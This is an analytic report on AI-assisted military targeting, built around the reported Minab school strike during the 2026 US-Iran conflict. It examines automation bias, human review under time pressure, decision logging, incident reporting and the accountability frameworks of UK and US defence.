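The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. US officials have confirmed that AI played a part but have given few details. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video message quoted by RTÉ that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". He has also said that humans make the final decisions.

Most of what is known about those tools comes from the press. The Washington Post, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, cited sources saying that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude is only one part of Maven. According to CSIS, language models let staff query Maven's data in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

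Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* goes further than the evidence when it suggests that Cooper confirmed that US forces had reached the army's goal of a thousand decisions an hour. Cooper said only that processes which used to take hours or days now take seconds. The thousand or so targets struck on the first day average about 42 an hour, but that figure excludes the nominations that staff considered and dismissed, and nobody has published how many there were.

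On that first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon says its investigation continues. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the inquiry has been nearly complete for months and that officials intend to delay its release.

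The fullest account of the targeting therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg for an investigation that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described a series of smaller failures, including outdated intelligence, too little time to finalise targets, cuts to the staff who protect civilians and too much reliance on AI.

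The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as military. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that some US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

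Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports more of Bloomberg's findings about the checks. Before the attack, Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams assess who is near a target and suggest less dangerous options, but none of their members reviewed the site. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

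In March, Albergotti (2026) had placed the emphasis elsewhere in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. His sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had gathered the intelligence and analysed the images. The two accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the database, and others later relied on software to catch the mistake, which it did not do. If the officials are right, this was a case of automation bias.

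None of this is evidence that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack alone, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in selecting the target. In October, retired US general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A human who makes the final decision can still rely heavily on AI.

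The case also shows why the independence of a check matters more than the number of reviewers. Albergotti says human reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. With outdated information and no comparison of old and new images, he writes, they would have had little reason to doubt this one. More reviewers with the same record would probably have approved it too. The missing evidence was easy to find elsewhere, since the school had its own website and, according to Reuters, appeared in Iranian business listings.

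### The dispute over speed

Experts cited by Tech Brew say that human review at this pace is becoming a rubber stamp. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western forces cannot both target at machine speed and keep their present form of oversight. He explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still divide a coalition or turn a local community against the forces that depend on its help. No fixed rule settles such questions, so they are hard to answer in seconds.

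The case for speed is that delay does harm. A battery that is shelling a river crossing kills more soldiers the longer it survives, and guns that move every 20 minutes will be gone before a two-hour review ends. The Washington Post reported that the pairing of Maven and Claude in Iran was reducing the enemy's ability to strike back.

CSIS argues that faster targeting does not have to weaken judgement, because people can validate the AI's labels in the same software. It quotes an estimate by Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and only 3 percent analysing it. At that rate, an hour's work included less than two minutes of analysis. If software cut the collecting to six minutes, an analyst could spend four minutes on analysis, more than twice as long as before, and still finish in ten.

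A headquarters may not use the time this way, though. The Minab accounts describe the opposite, with less time for target lists and more trust in the software. An army that wanted to show that its reviewers were checking the nominations could publish how long reviews took and what share of nominations were rejected. A low rejection rate would not prove that reviewers were approving nominations without checking them, since the nominations might be good, so the army would also need results from tests with planted errors.

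How much a commander loses by waiting also depends on the target. A howitzer may leave within minutes, but a walled compound will still be there next week. Commanders may want to hit a thousand fixed sites at once, before the enemy can respond, but this doesn't justify rushing the checks, because staff can do them in the months beforehand.

For moving targets, waiting for a review can cause more delay than the review itself. One reviewer who takes three minutes per nomination can handle 20 an hour. If 40 arrive in an hour, the last one waits about an hour. A second reviewer, working on separate nominations, would remove the queue without shortening any review. Careful checking therefore depends mainly on staffing, and an army that uses AI to cut its targeting staff may lose the reviewers it needs. More reviewers won't help if a gun is already firing on friendly troops, because soldiers may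 die during even a three-minute review. The commander then has to accept a quicker check or rely on limits set beforehand.

### Earlier judgement and machine review

Summers wants allied governments to agree now, before the systems are fully integrated, on which judgements should remain human. Allies differ in how readily they use force, so an agreement would have to allow for stricter national rules. The AutoPractices toolkit also favours setting limits early, including limits on the types of target.

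A headquarters could apply this by having lawyers, policy advisers and civilian-harm specialists examine fixed sites before an operation, without time pressure. For moving targets, they would set the conditions under which guns may fire, such as a minimum distance from houses. During the operation, reviewers would only need to check whether those conditions held and whether anything had changed.

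Early judgements can go out of date. Somebody had judged the Minab site to be military years before the strike, and may have been right at the time. Every such judgement therefore needs an expiry date, as a commander's authorisation does. After that date, the software should withhold the site from the target list until a person has looked at recent evidence.

AI could help to find that evidence. In the procedure that Albergotti describes, reviewers who notice an anomaly ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. A headquarters could instead have software compare images of every fixed target first, then have people examine the changes it finds and a random sample of the sites where it finds none. Software could also search public websites for schools and clinics. These tasks would suit a machine well because the work is dull, the volume is huge and a false alarm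 takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time.

Zee News, citing Bloomberg, reports that since Minab, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the matter said the functions had already found some anomalies. No figures are available for how many outdated records they miss.

A machine reviewer has to meet the same test of independence as a human one. If it uses only the database that produced the nomination, it can find contradictions within the database but not a school that the database omits. It may also make people less careful. Even before Maven had these functions, staff at Central Command reportedly expected it to catch outdated intelligence, and they may rely on it more now. Testers could check this by planting outdated records and comparing how many the staff catch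 with and without the new functions.

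## Recording decisions and reporting incidents

When the checks fail and a shell hits the wrong target, investigators need a decision record to work out which step went wrong. This is a stored account of what the system showed, what the human did with it, when, and why. Without one, investigators have to rely on people's memories, and outsiders on leaks, as they still do for the strike on the school in Minab.

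### A record of one nomination

In this version of the example, the detector marks the object at the edge of a wood at 14:20, and the analyst forwards the nomination. The guns fire, and a drone then finds a wrecked farm lorry. The record might look like this.

| Item | Entry | Who or what enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software version | Detector 3.2, display 1.8, threshold 70% | Software |
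| Input data and their time | Satellite image taken at 11:40, processed at 12:25; drone report from 13:10 | Software |
| Output as displayed | "Towed howitzer", 7th of 22 on the list; "no heat found" in a closed infrared panel | Software |
| Confidence value | Howitzer 80%, lorry 15%, decoy 5% | Software |
| Who saw it | Analyst, 14:20 to 14:21; targeting officer, 14:24 to 14:26 | Software |
| What they checked | Both opened the satellite close-up; the analyst opened the drone report for six seconds; neither opened the infrared panel | Software |
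| Decision | Analyst accepted it unchanged at 14:21; officer approved it at 14:26 | Software |
| Reason | "Barrel visible in satellite image, drone report confirms" | Analyst |
| Authority | Commander's authorisation of 06:00, which requires a second source | Targeting officer |
| Outcome | Battery fired at 14:31; drone video at 15:05 shows a destroyed lorry and no gun | Damage analyst |

The record of a targeting decision needs to include the AI system's full output as the analyst saw it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. If the record contains only the nominated target, an investigator can't tell whether it was at the top of the list, where a hurried officer might approve it more readily.

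### Tracing the error

The investigators start with the data. A sharper image from the same morning shows that the object was already a lorry at 11:40, with a long pipe on its trailer, so the age of the image did not cause the mistake. The drone crew had seen only a shape under the trees and had copied the word "howitzer" from the detector's mark, so their report, the second source, partly repeated the first.

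Next, the investigators run version 3.2 of the detector on the stored image. It again gives 80 percent for a howitzer, which rules out a fault in transmission and confirms that the model misread the pipe. One error does not prove that the model is defective, so they also check how well its scores are calibrated across many records. Those records will mostly show outcomes for objects that the guns fired on, because usually nobody checks a rejected nomination afterward. A headquarters can correct for this by sending drones to inspect a random sample of the rejected objects.

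Investigators judge the display by checking how other analysts used it. That day, 40 nominations had contrary infrared evidence, and analysts opened the panel for only three. A panel that nearly everyone misses is probably badly placed. If analysts had opened it for 37 of the 40, the investigators would look more closely at this analyst.

The log also shows that the analyst had handled 41 nominations in the previous hour, or one every 88 seconds. The staff had set that pace, and it made the analyst's mistake likely.

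The trace shows faults in the data, the model, the display and the human work. The investigators can decide what to fix first by asking which single correction would have stopped this strike. If the drone report had included the source of its label, the second-source rule would have blocked the nomination, whatever the model and the analyst did.

### The USS Vincennes tapes

US investigators carried out a reconstruction of this kind after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's data tapes were carried by hand to a naval weapons centre under a chain of custody, a record of who holds the evidence at every stage. Specialists used the tapes to reconstruct what the operators had done at their consoles, and the investigators combined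 this with the crew's testimony in a timeline. The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between first detecting the airliner and deciding to fire.

The tapes showed no fault in the sensors. The altitude reports to the captain were also correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a sailor began reporting that it was descending, although his own read-out would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the read-out in front of him. He testified that he had relied on people he knew to be reliable. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

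The reconstruction also led to proposals for changing the display. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. He also thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

The tapes could not show why the sailor had misreported the altitude. The investigators asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist for help, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the most reasonable explanation was stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack rejects information that does not fit. Crist also thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Both men had the same tapes, which recorded what the consoles showed but not how much each report influenced the captain.

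Without the tapes, the false claim that the aircraft was descending might have gone uncorrected. The ship's situation report after the engagement contradicted the tapes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the aircraft was diving and overstated its speed.

### Automatic logs and human reasons

A log entry that reads only "14:21, approved" proves that someone using the analyst's account pressed a button. It doesn't show whether the analyst carefully compared two images or looked at neither. If the strike turns out to be wrong, investigators can use the entry to assign blame but not to find the cause.

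Fuller automatic logs take little effort because the software writes them while people work. They show which panels an analyst opened and for how long, but not whether the analyst understood them. They also omit everything that happens away from the screen, such as a phone call to the drone crew. Only the analyst can record what the call established and why it mattered.

People can give false or careless reasons, so investigators should compare the reasons people write with the record of what they opened. In the example, the analyst wrote that the drone report confirmed the howitzer, but had the report open for only six seconds. In that time, the analyst could have read one word and missed that the crew had not seen a gun.

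The analyst also has to write the reason before anyone knows the outcome, because afterwards a lucky guess can look like good judgement. The software can lock each entry and add any correction as a new one. *Transforming in Contact* (Samuel, 2026), a set of proposals for US government agencies, calls for tamper-evident logs of inputs, model versions, outputs and human decisions. One common way to build these is a hash chain, in which the software computes a short code from each entry and the code of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes every later code, so an inspector who keeps a copy of the latest code outside the unit will notice. This exposes later changes but can't detect an entry that was false from the start.

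### Recorders and records scaled to risk

The AutoPractices Project proposes a recorder like the "black box" in an airliner. Instead of a physical device, it could be a network connection that sends data to remote storage. It would keep data on malfunctions and accidents, and could also record events from the point of view of the people involved. A corps would also need local storage, since the enemy may jam the network during an attack that investigators later want to examine.

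An AI recorder has to let testers run a decision again, unlike an aircraft recorder, which stores readings for engineers to interpret. It must therefore preserve the input and the exact model. A version number may not be enough to identify that model. The toolkit warns that systems can go through "tiny AI lifecycles" in the field, collecting new data and retraining on them, in which case the unit has to save a copy of the model after each change. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the recorder has to store their settings and the answer the officer read.

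Most of these records need little storage. If each nomination's record takes up 50 megabytes, 300 nominations a day need 15 gigabytes, and 180 days of them need 2.7 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Video needs far more, since 20 drones recording around the clock at 5 megabits a second produce about a terabyte a day. The corps could keep the clip that the analyst watched, which is about 19 megabytes if it lasts 30 seconds, and delete most of the rest sooner.

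*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests another way to keep records manageable. The logbook of an autonomous platform could condense uneventful periods and draw attention to changes and ambiguities, which would make a long patrol much easier to review. But if software decides what was uneventful, it will also condense periods in which it missed something important, such as a howitzer. The unit therefore needs to keep a random sample of the raw footage. It also has to keep evidence until the people who will use it need it. Samuel wants fixed reviews, for example after 30, 90 and 180 days, and the last of these would achieve little if the unit had deleted its data after a month.

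The AutoPractices toolkit recommends stricter documentation for higher-risk uses. If a mark only leads to a drone taking a closer look, the automatic entries are probably enough. For a target nomination, the analyst would add a reason. If civilians are nearby, each reviewer could write a separate reason and the lawyer could record the advice given. Because staff may misjudge the risk, the automatic entries should be equally detailed at every level of risk.

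Some armed forces already have rules that would help an investigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) is a directive on dependable AI that covers object detection and software for developing courses of action. It requires documents and images produced with the help of AI to be clearly labelled as such. If the risk is major or higher, staff should record why they chose AI over existing technology. When AI advises an operator, staff should identify the other sources of information and their origins, which helps to show how much the AI may have influenced the operator. Such records explain why a force adopted a detector and what it contributed, but an investigator also needs to know why an analyst trusted it on a particular occasion.

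### Reporting incidents and near misses

A decision record helps the wider force only if someone notices a problem and reports it. CSET recommends documenting both system flaws and user mistakes in reports modeled on the services' existing mishap reports. Including both makes sense because the person who files the report often can't tell which it was. In the example, what first looked like an analyst's mistake was traced to a poor drone report and a hidden panel.

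Military safety programmes also collect reports of events in which nobody got hurt. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 10* (2026), which covers accident management across British defence, a "safety occurrence" includes accidents, near misses, unsafe acts and unsafe conditions. The corps could sort its AI problems in the same way:

- **Accident:** the guns hit a farm lorry.
- **Near miss:** the targeting officer recognises the lorry and stops the request.
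- **Unsafe act:** an analyst approves a nomination without opening the image.
- **Unsafe condition:** the screen counts two reports from one image as separate sources.

Near misses are valuable because there are more of them to study. If the checks stop 95 of every 100 wrong nominations, the headquarters has 19 near misses for each error that gets through. However, near misses are a biased sample because they are all errors that the checks can catch. They would probably include confusion between lorries and howitzers, but not an outdated database entry that every reviewer accepted, so they can't replace the search for errors that nobody has noticed.

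To report the lorry, the shift leader needs to enter only the nomination number and a sentence or two, because the software can attach the record. The officer who collects such reports (see the next section) sends the report to several people. Testers collect more images of lorries carrying pipes and measure how often the detector gets them wrong. Trainers add the image to the operators' course, and designers move the infrared result to the front of the screen. The staff changes the drone report form so that crews have to say what they themselves saw.

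The commander must decide whether to keep using the detector before all of this is finished. JSP 936 requires British forces to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. This rule is easier to apply if the bounds are numerical. For example, the corps could suspend the detector when more than a set share of its recent marks prove wrong. The AutoPractices toolkit also proposes that a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts review the system after use and compare the results with the original risk assessment. The panel would document whether the force can keep using the system or must update, pause or discontinue it.

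The toolkit calls for "curated feedback", meaning that people review the reported data before using them to update the model. An analyst may have reported a real howitzer as a lorry, and without a review the model would learn the mistake. Testers also need to keep some of the reported images out of training, because a model will probably do better on images it has trained on than on new ones. The toolkit adds that forces should not apply lessons from one setting directly to another. A fix that works for farm lorries in one valley could make the detector miss real guns elsewhere.

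Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. The analysts' notes on the Minab site reportedly did not. A simple safeguard is to tell each person who files a report what happened as a result, so that anyone who hears nothing within a week knows to ask.

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because a unit with few reports may have few errors or may not be reporting them. Instructors can help distinguish the two by planting errors. If an instructor plants 20 errors over a month and the unit reports eight, it is reporting about 40 percent of them. If it also reported 12 real errors, the true number was probably closer to 30. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to notice as real ones.

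### Workload, secrecy and blame

Commanders can object that soldiers under fire have no time to write. At thirty seconds each, writing reasons for 300 nominations a day would take two and a half hours. A short voice note would be quicker, and the software could fill in everything else. Waiting until the end of the shift to record the reasons is riskier, because people's memories can differ sharply from what the screen showed, as the Vincennes inquiry found.

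Devitt suggests a way for commanders to record some decisions in advance, when they are under less pressure. After working with a system in training and simulations, a commander could write an "advance control directive" setting out what the system may do. She compares this to an advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want in case they later can't decide. If something goes wrong, a legal review can compare the system's actions with the directive. Her proposal concerns autonomous weapons, and she leaves the directive's legal form open. For a decision-support system, a similar document could record the general grounds for firing at a type of target, so that analysts would only have to confirm that the conditions held and note anything unusual. But it would show only what the commander intended, so investigators would still need to know what the analyst saw.

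Secrecy is a harder problem. An enemy who obtained a file of the detector's mistakes would learn which decoys work, and the drone video may reveal where the drones fly. Forces can limit access and still allow outside scrutiny. Samuel proposes that agencies define in advance what access inspectors general and the relevant committees of Congress will have. Contracts would also oblige suppliers to give investigators what they need promptly, with protection for trade secrets. Agreeing on access beforehand matters because a ministry has the strongest motive to withhold a record just after an embarrassing strike. The victims' families would still have no such access, and national rules may keep the records from allies too.

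Fear of blame can stop people from reporting. JSP 936 requires British defence organisations to build a culture where people of any rank feel safe discussing potential problems with an AI system. Samuel wants secure channels and legal protection for whistleblowers. Such measures help, but a junior analyst will pay more attention to how the last person who reported a mistake was treated.

An account of an error can be used both to prevent similar errors and to punish the people responsible, and these uses conflict. In the Vincennes inquiry, the captain and two of his officers were formal parties to the investigation, so some of the people best placed to explain the decision also had reason to worry about their careers. One compromise is to promise that a prompt, honest report will not lead to discipline for an ordinary mistake. The promise could not cover deliberate violations or suspected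 war crimes. Criminal investigators would still have access to the automatic log in every case, so nobody could hide evidence by putting it in a safety report.

People who expect an inquiry may also write records to protect themselves, using phrases such as "All checks complete" that sound careful but cannot be tested. Analysts will find it harder to rely on stock phrases if they must record the strongest evidence against the nomination on the form, and a reader can compare their answer with the log of opened panels. Supervisors should read a few of these answers every week, since analysts will soon stop writing useful reasons if nobody reads them.

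The AutoPractices toolkit says its recorder would require explainable AI to document the system's reasoning. JSP 936, however, acknowledges that explaining an individual decision in human terms can be difficult or impossible, and relies on testing to establish how well a system performs. If the model writes "fresh wheel tracks" beside a nomination, the record should keep that explanation because the analyst read it and it may have influenced the approval. The explanation is not evidence of how the model reached its output, but testers can investigate that later if the image and model are stored.

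### Whether records change behaviour

Analysts may check more carefully if they know someone will read their reasons, but they may also become more timid. An analyst who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong has to defend the decision alone, whereas one who agreed with it can point to the 80 percent on the screen. A form that requires reasons only for rejections makes this worse, because approval becomes the quickest choice as well as the safest. The form should therefore require the same amount of writing for approvals and rejections.

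There is not yet enough evidence to tell which effect is stronger. The AutoPractices toolkit relies on its participants' judgement, and CSET relies on a comparison with mishap reporting. The toolkit notes that documentation does not reduce risk unless the organisation values honest feedback, and that a culture of speed may work against this. Investigators learn more from a full record than from a record of the approval alone, but this doesn't show that the analyst who wrote the full record made a better decision.

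An army could test during an exercise whether writing reasons helps analysts catch errors. It would randomly assign shifts either to write reasons or to rely on the automatic log, and plant the same wrong nominations in both groups. If analysts normally catch 70 percent of the planted errors and written reasons raise this to 80 percent, the army would need about 290 planted errors in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if some analysts are much better than others. The trial should also measure how many real howitzers each group rejects and how long each decision takes.

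## Naming the people who answer for AI use

A decision record shows what people did, but an investigator also needs to know what each of them was supposed to do. In the farm lorry case, the analyst, the staff who set the pace, the drone crew and the designer of the screen could all say that somebody else should have caught the mistake. A force can prevent some of this by deciding beforehand what each person answers for.

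### Dividing the work

At least six roles affect what happens to a nomination. The right-hand column gives an assumption that would leave a gap.

| Role | What the person answers for | A risky assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Where and when the unit uses the detector, and the decision to fire | The lawyer and the testers have already approved it |
| Operator | Examining each nomination and reporting faults | The next reviewer will look properly |
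| Legal adviser | Advice on whether an attack would be lawful, and on which facts that depends | The facts in the file are current |
| Developer | The training data, the test results and the known weaknesses | Operators will catch the errors |
| Buyer | A contract that secures evidence, updates and access to data | The supplier has tested the system for this use |
| Integrator | Fitting the system to the headquarters' databases, screens and procedures | Both sides understand the data in the same way |

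The integrator is the least familiar of these. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) use the word in *Integrators at war* for the people who make an AI system fit the organisation that will use it. They may be project managers, lawyers, systems engineers or specialists in how people use machines. They tell developers how the staff works and help users understand what the system displays. The article concerns decisions to go to war, but a headquarters in the field needs the same work. In the corps, an integrator would have noticed that the drone report form had no space for the source of a label.

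As an example of what can happen without integrators, Müller and colleagues describe the Signal chat in which senior US officials discussed a coming operation in Yemen. The encryption worked, but a journalist ended up in the group because one official's phone had saved the journalist's number under the wrong name after an automatic suggestion. If the officials had consulted a trained integrator before choosing the app, the integrator would probably have asked how members could check whose number was whose.

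The Minab strike suggests how people in different roles can each assume that a task is someone else's responsibility. If the press accounts are right, some staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not regard as its job.

Several reviewers may be no better than one if each relies on the others to catch mistakes. If three people each catch 70 percent of wrong nominations, and their mistakes are independent, fewer than 3 in 100 get past all three. If each catches only 30 percent because they are relying on the other two, about 34 in 100 get through, which is more than the 30 that one careful person working alone would miss.

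JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, is meant to prevent this. Under the directive, the operator is not solely responsible for how a system behaves. Those who govern a project must name the people responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. They must also state who is ultimately accountable in every agreed context of use, and check this again when the context changes. The corps would therefore have to review the list of names as well as the test results when it crosses the river.

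Under the directive, the buyer should demand evidence of a supplier's competence and consider long-term access to data and models. But a buyer can enforce such terms only if it understands the evidence. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that the ministry still needs help to become an "intelligent customer" of AI, and that its contracts do not yet suit how AI works.

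### What the law requires of a commander

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation to attack has decided on an attack, and so has the same duty as if an analyst had made the recommendation. Software cannot take over the duty, because the law imposes it on people.

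How much checking is feasible depends on the time and information available. A targeting officer who could have opened contrary evidence with one click and had no need to hurry would struggle to show that the check was adequate. An officer who compared two independent sources and was fooled by a good decoy may have met the duty, even though the guns hit the wrong object.

Command responsibility is a separate rule, which makes commanders liable for crimes that their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a military commander with effective control over the forces is criminally responsible if:

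1. the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit crimes;
2. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the proper authorities;
3. the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

The United Kingdom is a party to both treaties. The United States is a party to neither, but its military's law of war manual also recognises command responsibility and a duty to take feasible precautions.

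Incident reports help establish what a commander should have known. A commander who reads that the detector keeps marking farm lorries as targets, and changes nothing, will find it hard to plead ignorance. However, command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and an analyst's honest mistake usually isn't one, since most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Many wrong strikes that involve AI would therefore leave nobody criminally liable. The state may still be responsible for what its forces did, and the force can discipline or remove those who were careless, but accountability for these errors depends mostly on the force's own rules.

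In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK Government agreed with a parliamentary committee that people cannot transfer accountability for the use of weapons to machines. It assigns that accountability through the chain of command, rules of engagement and named holders of safety duties. This rules out blaming the software, but does not establish how much of the judgement the accountable person exercises.

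In December 2025, members of the UK Ministry of Defence's ethics panel warned that human judgement could become less central, even without a rule change, if systems built around the needs of machines gradually take over legal and ethical checks (*AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2025). The panel wanted the ministry to establish ways for people to disagree with the machine. It also warned that software used well before a targeting decision can have a large but "invisible" influence on it.

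### The British senior officers

Under JSP 936, each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer must ensure that all AI projects in the organisation have suitable assurance and that competent people fill the necessary roles. When a system passes from developers to an operational force, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each year, the organisation's executive board also sends the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, a statement of AI ethical assurance with evidence that an auditor could check.

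The level of approval depends on the ethical risk. An organisation can approve minor and moderate risks itself, while major ones go to a defence-wide body. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

The rating's weakness is that it measures the risk that would remain if all safeguards worked as intended. A project team could assume that analysts will reject most false marks, rate the detector as a moderate risk and so avoid outside approval. The experiments on automation bias give good reason to test that assumption before relying on it.

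Müller and colleagues cite a critic who called the directive "a doctrine of process, not prohibition" and objected that it treats civilian deaths as a matter of trade-offs. The directive lists no forbidden systems, because the ministry thinks compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. But it does forbid adopting AI when its assurance is too uncertain, and it requires a halt when severe harm is occurring. The larger gap is that it does not name the person who must order the halt.

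The UK Ministry of Defence describes much of the directive as an "aiming point", because many supporting tools were unfinished in 2024. It says organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

### The first annual statements

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises statements from 17 organisations. These organisations include the Army, Royal Navy, Royal Air Force, Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, the main procurement and research bodies, the defence police, a steel manufacturer and the maker of Britain's nuclear warheads. Over half had introduced AI ethics guidance and training by October 2025. A minority had not yet begun to use AI.

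The ministry judges its implementation to be at a "formative stage". In their statements, all the organisations said their greatest difficulty was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. In some cases, technical experts help the senior officer alongside their main jobs, but the organisations stressed the value of dedicated teams, especially in the larger ones. They also wanted more consistent contract terms and still found it hard to turn general policy into guidance for particular uses.

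These findings are useful because an official body admitted gaps in its own work. They are weaker evidence that the system works. The ministry concludes that governance matches the level of AI activity, but it published only a summary, not the statements behind it. The summary gives no count of incidents or of systems that a senior officer delayed, changed or stopped.

It also describes the senior officer's role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", and excludes system-level assurance and direct deployment from the officer's responsibilities. Under JSP 936, however, the receiving officer is expected to accept a system's risk. An officer can meet both expectations by having others produce the evidence and then reading it critically, but that takes time and expert help. Organisations may also interpret the job differently. The SSRO, which regulates defence contracts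 awarded without competition, describes its officer as providing guidance on ethics and best practice.

The UK Ministry of Defence does not appear to have published a 2026 edition. In December 2025 it was considering updating its responsible AI policy, and JSP 936 is due for review by November 2026. In the ministry's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the Defence Secretary and other leaders urged staff to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries.

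### Officers inside units

A senior officer at army headquarters will not know that a unit's AI detector marked nine lorries last night. CSET proposes a responsible AI officer in each military unit, who would pass on new guidance, teach colleagues about AI, report incidents to a higher authority and help reduce local risks. CSET models the role on the safety officer, a post that armed forces already understand.

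In the corps, this officer would receive the shift leader's report about the lorry, send it to the testers and trainers, and check a week later what they had done. The officer could also keep the list of who answers for the training data, the software version and each database connection. This work needs regular hours and a deputy for the night shift. If the commander adds it to a busy intelligence officer's duties, reports will wait until the intelligence work is done.

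An officer in a brigade can see a fault but needs a senior officer to press the supplier to correct it. The senior officer may never hear of the fault unless the unit officer reports it. The British report, citing CSET, endorses having working-level officers with a clear route to the senior officer, and calls early examples "a model for success". It does not describe those examples or give results, so the evidence for the model is still mostly the analogy with safety officers.

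### What became of the Pentagon's offices

The United States built its arrangements around a central office. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which would report directly to her, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division chairs a department-wide working council and co-chairs a NATO group on AI assurance. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer CDAO Activities*, a copy of Pentagon budget text, lists several planned pilots of the division's Responsible AI Toolkit for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. It is unclear whether those pilots took place.

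In 2025 the office lost many of its senior leaders and technical staff, and the Pentagon moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* quotes an official who promised that the move would add no layers of review. Some analysts feared that the move would sideline the office, but Andrew Mapes, one of its leaders, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had helped the office work faster. MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget* reports that the office also abolished its technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million for 2024.

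Both could be right, because an office can deliver software faster while its oversight work shrinks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on that work on 14 October 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) gives the main findings:

- In February 2026 the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts.
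- In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan remained incomplete.
- The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

Officials from four parts of the department said that during the break they had faced problems that closer collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the staffing needs and write a charter, but the AI office said it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was being restructured.

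The GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six responsible AI tenets. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so these answers cannot show how common the problems are.

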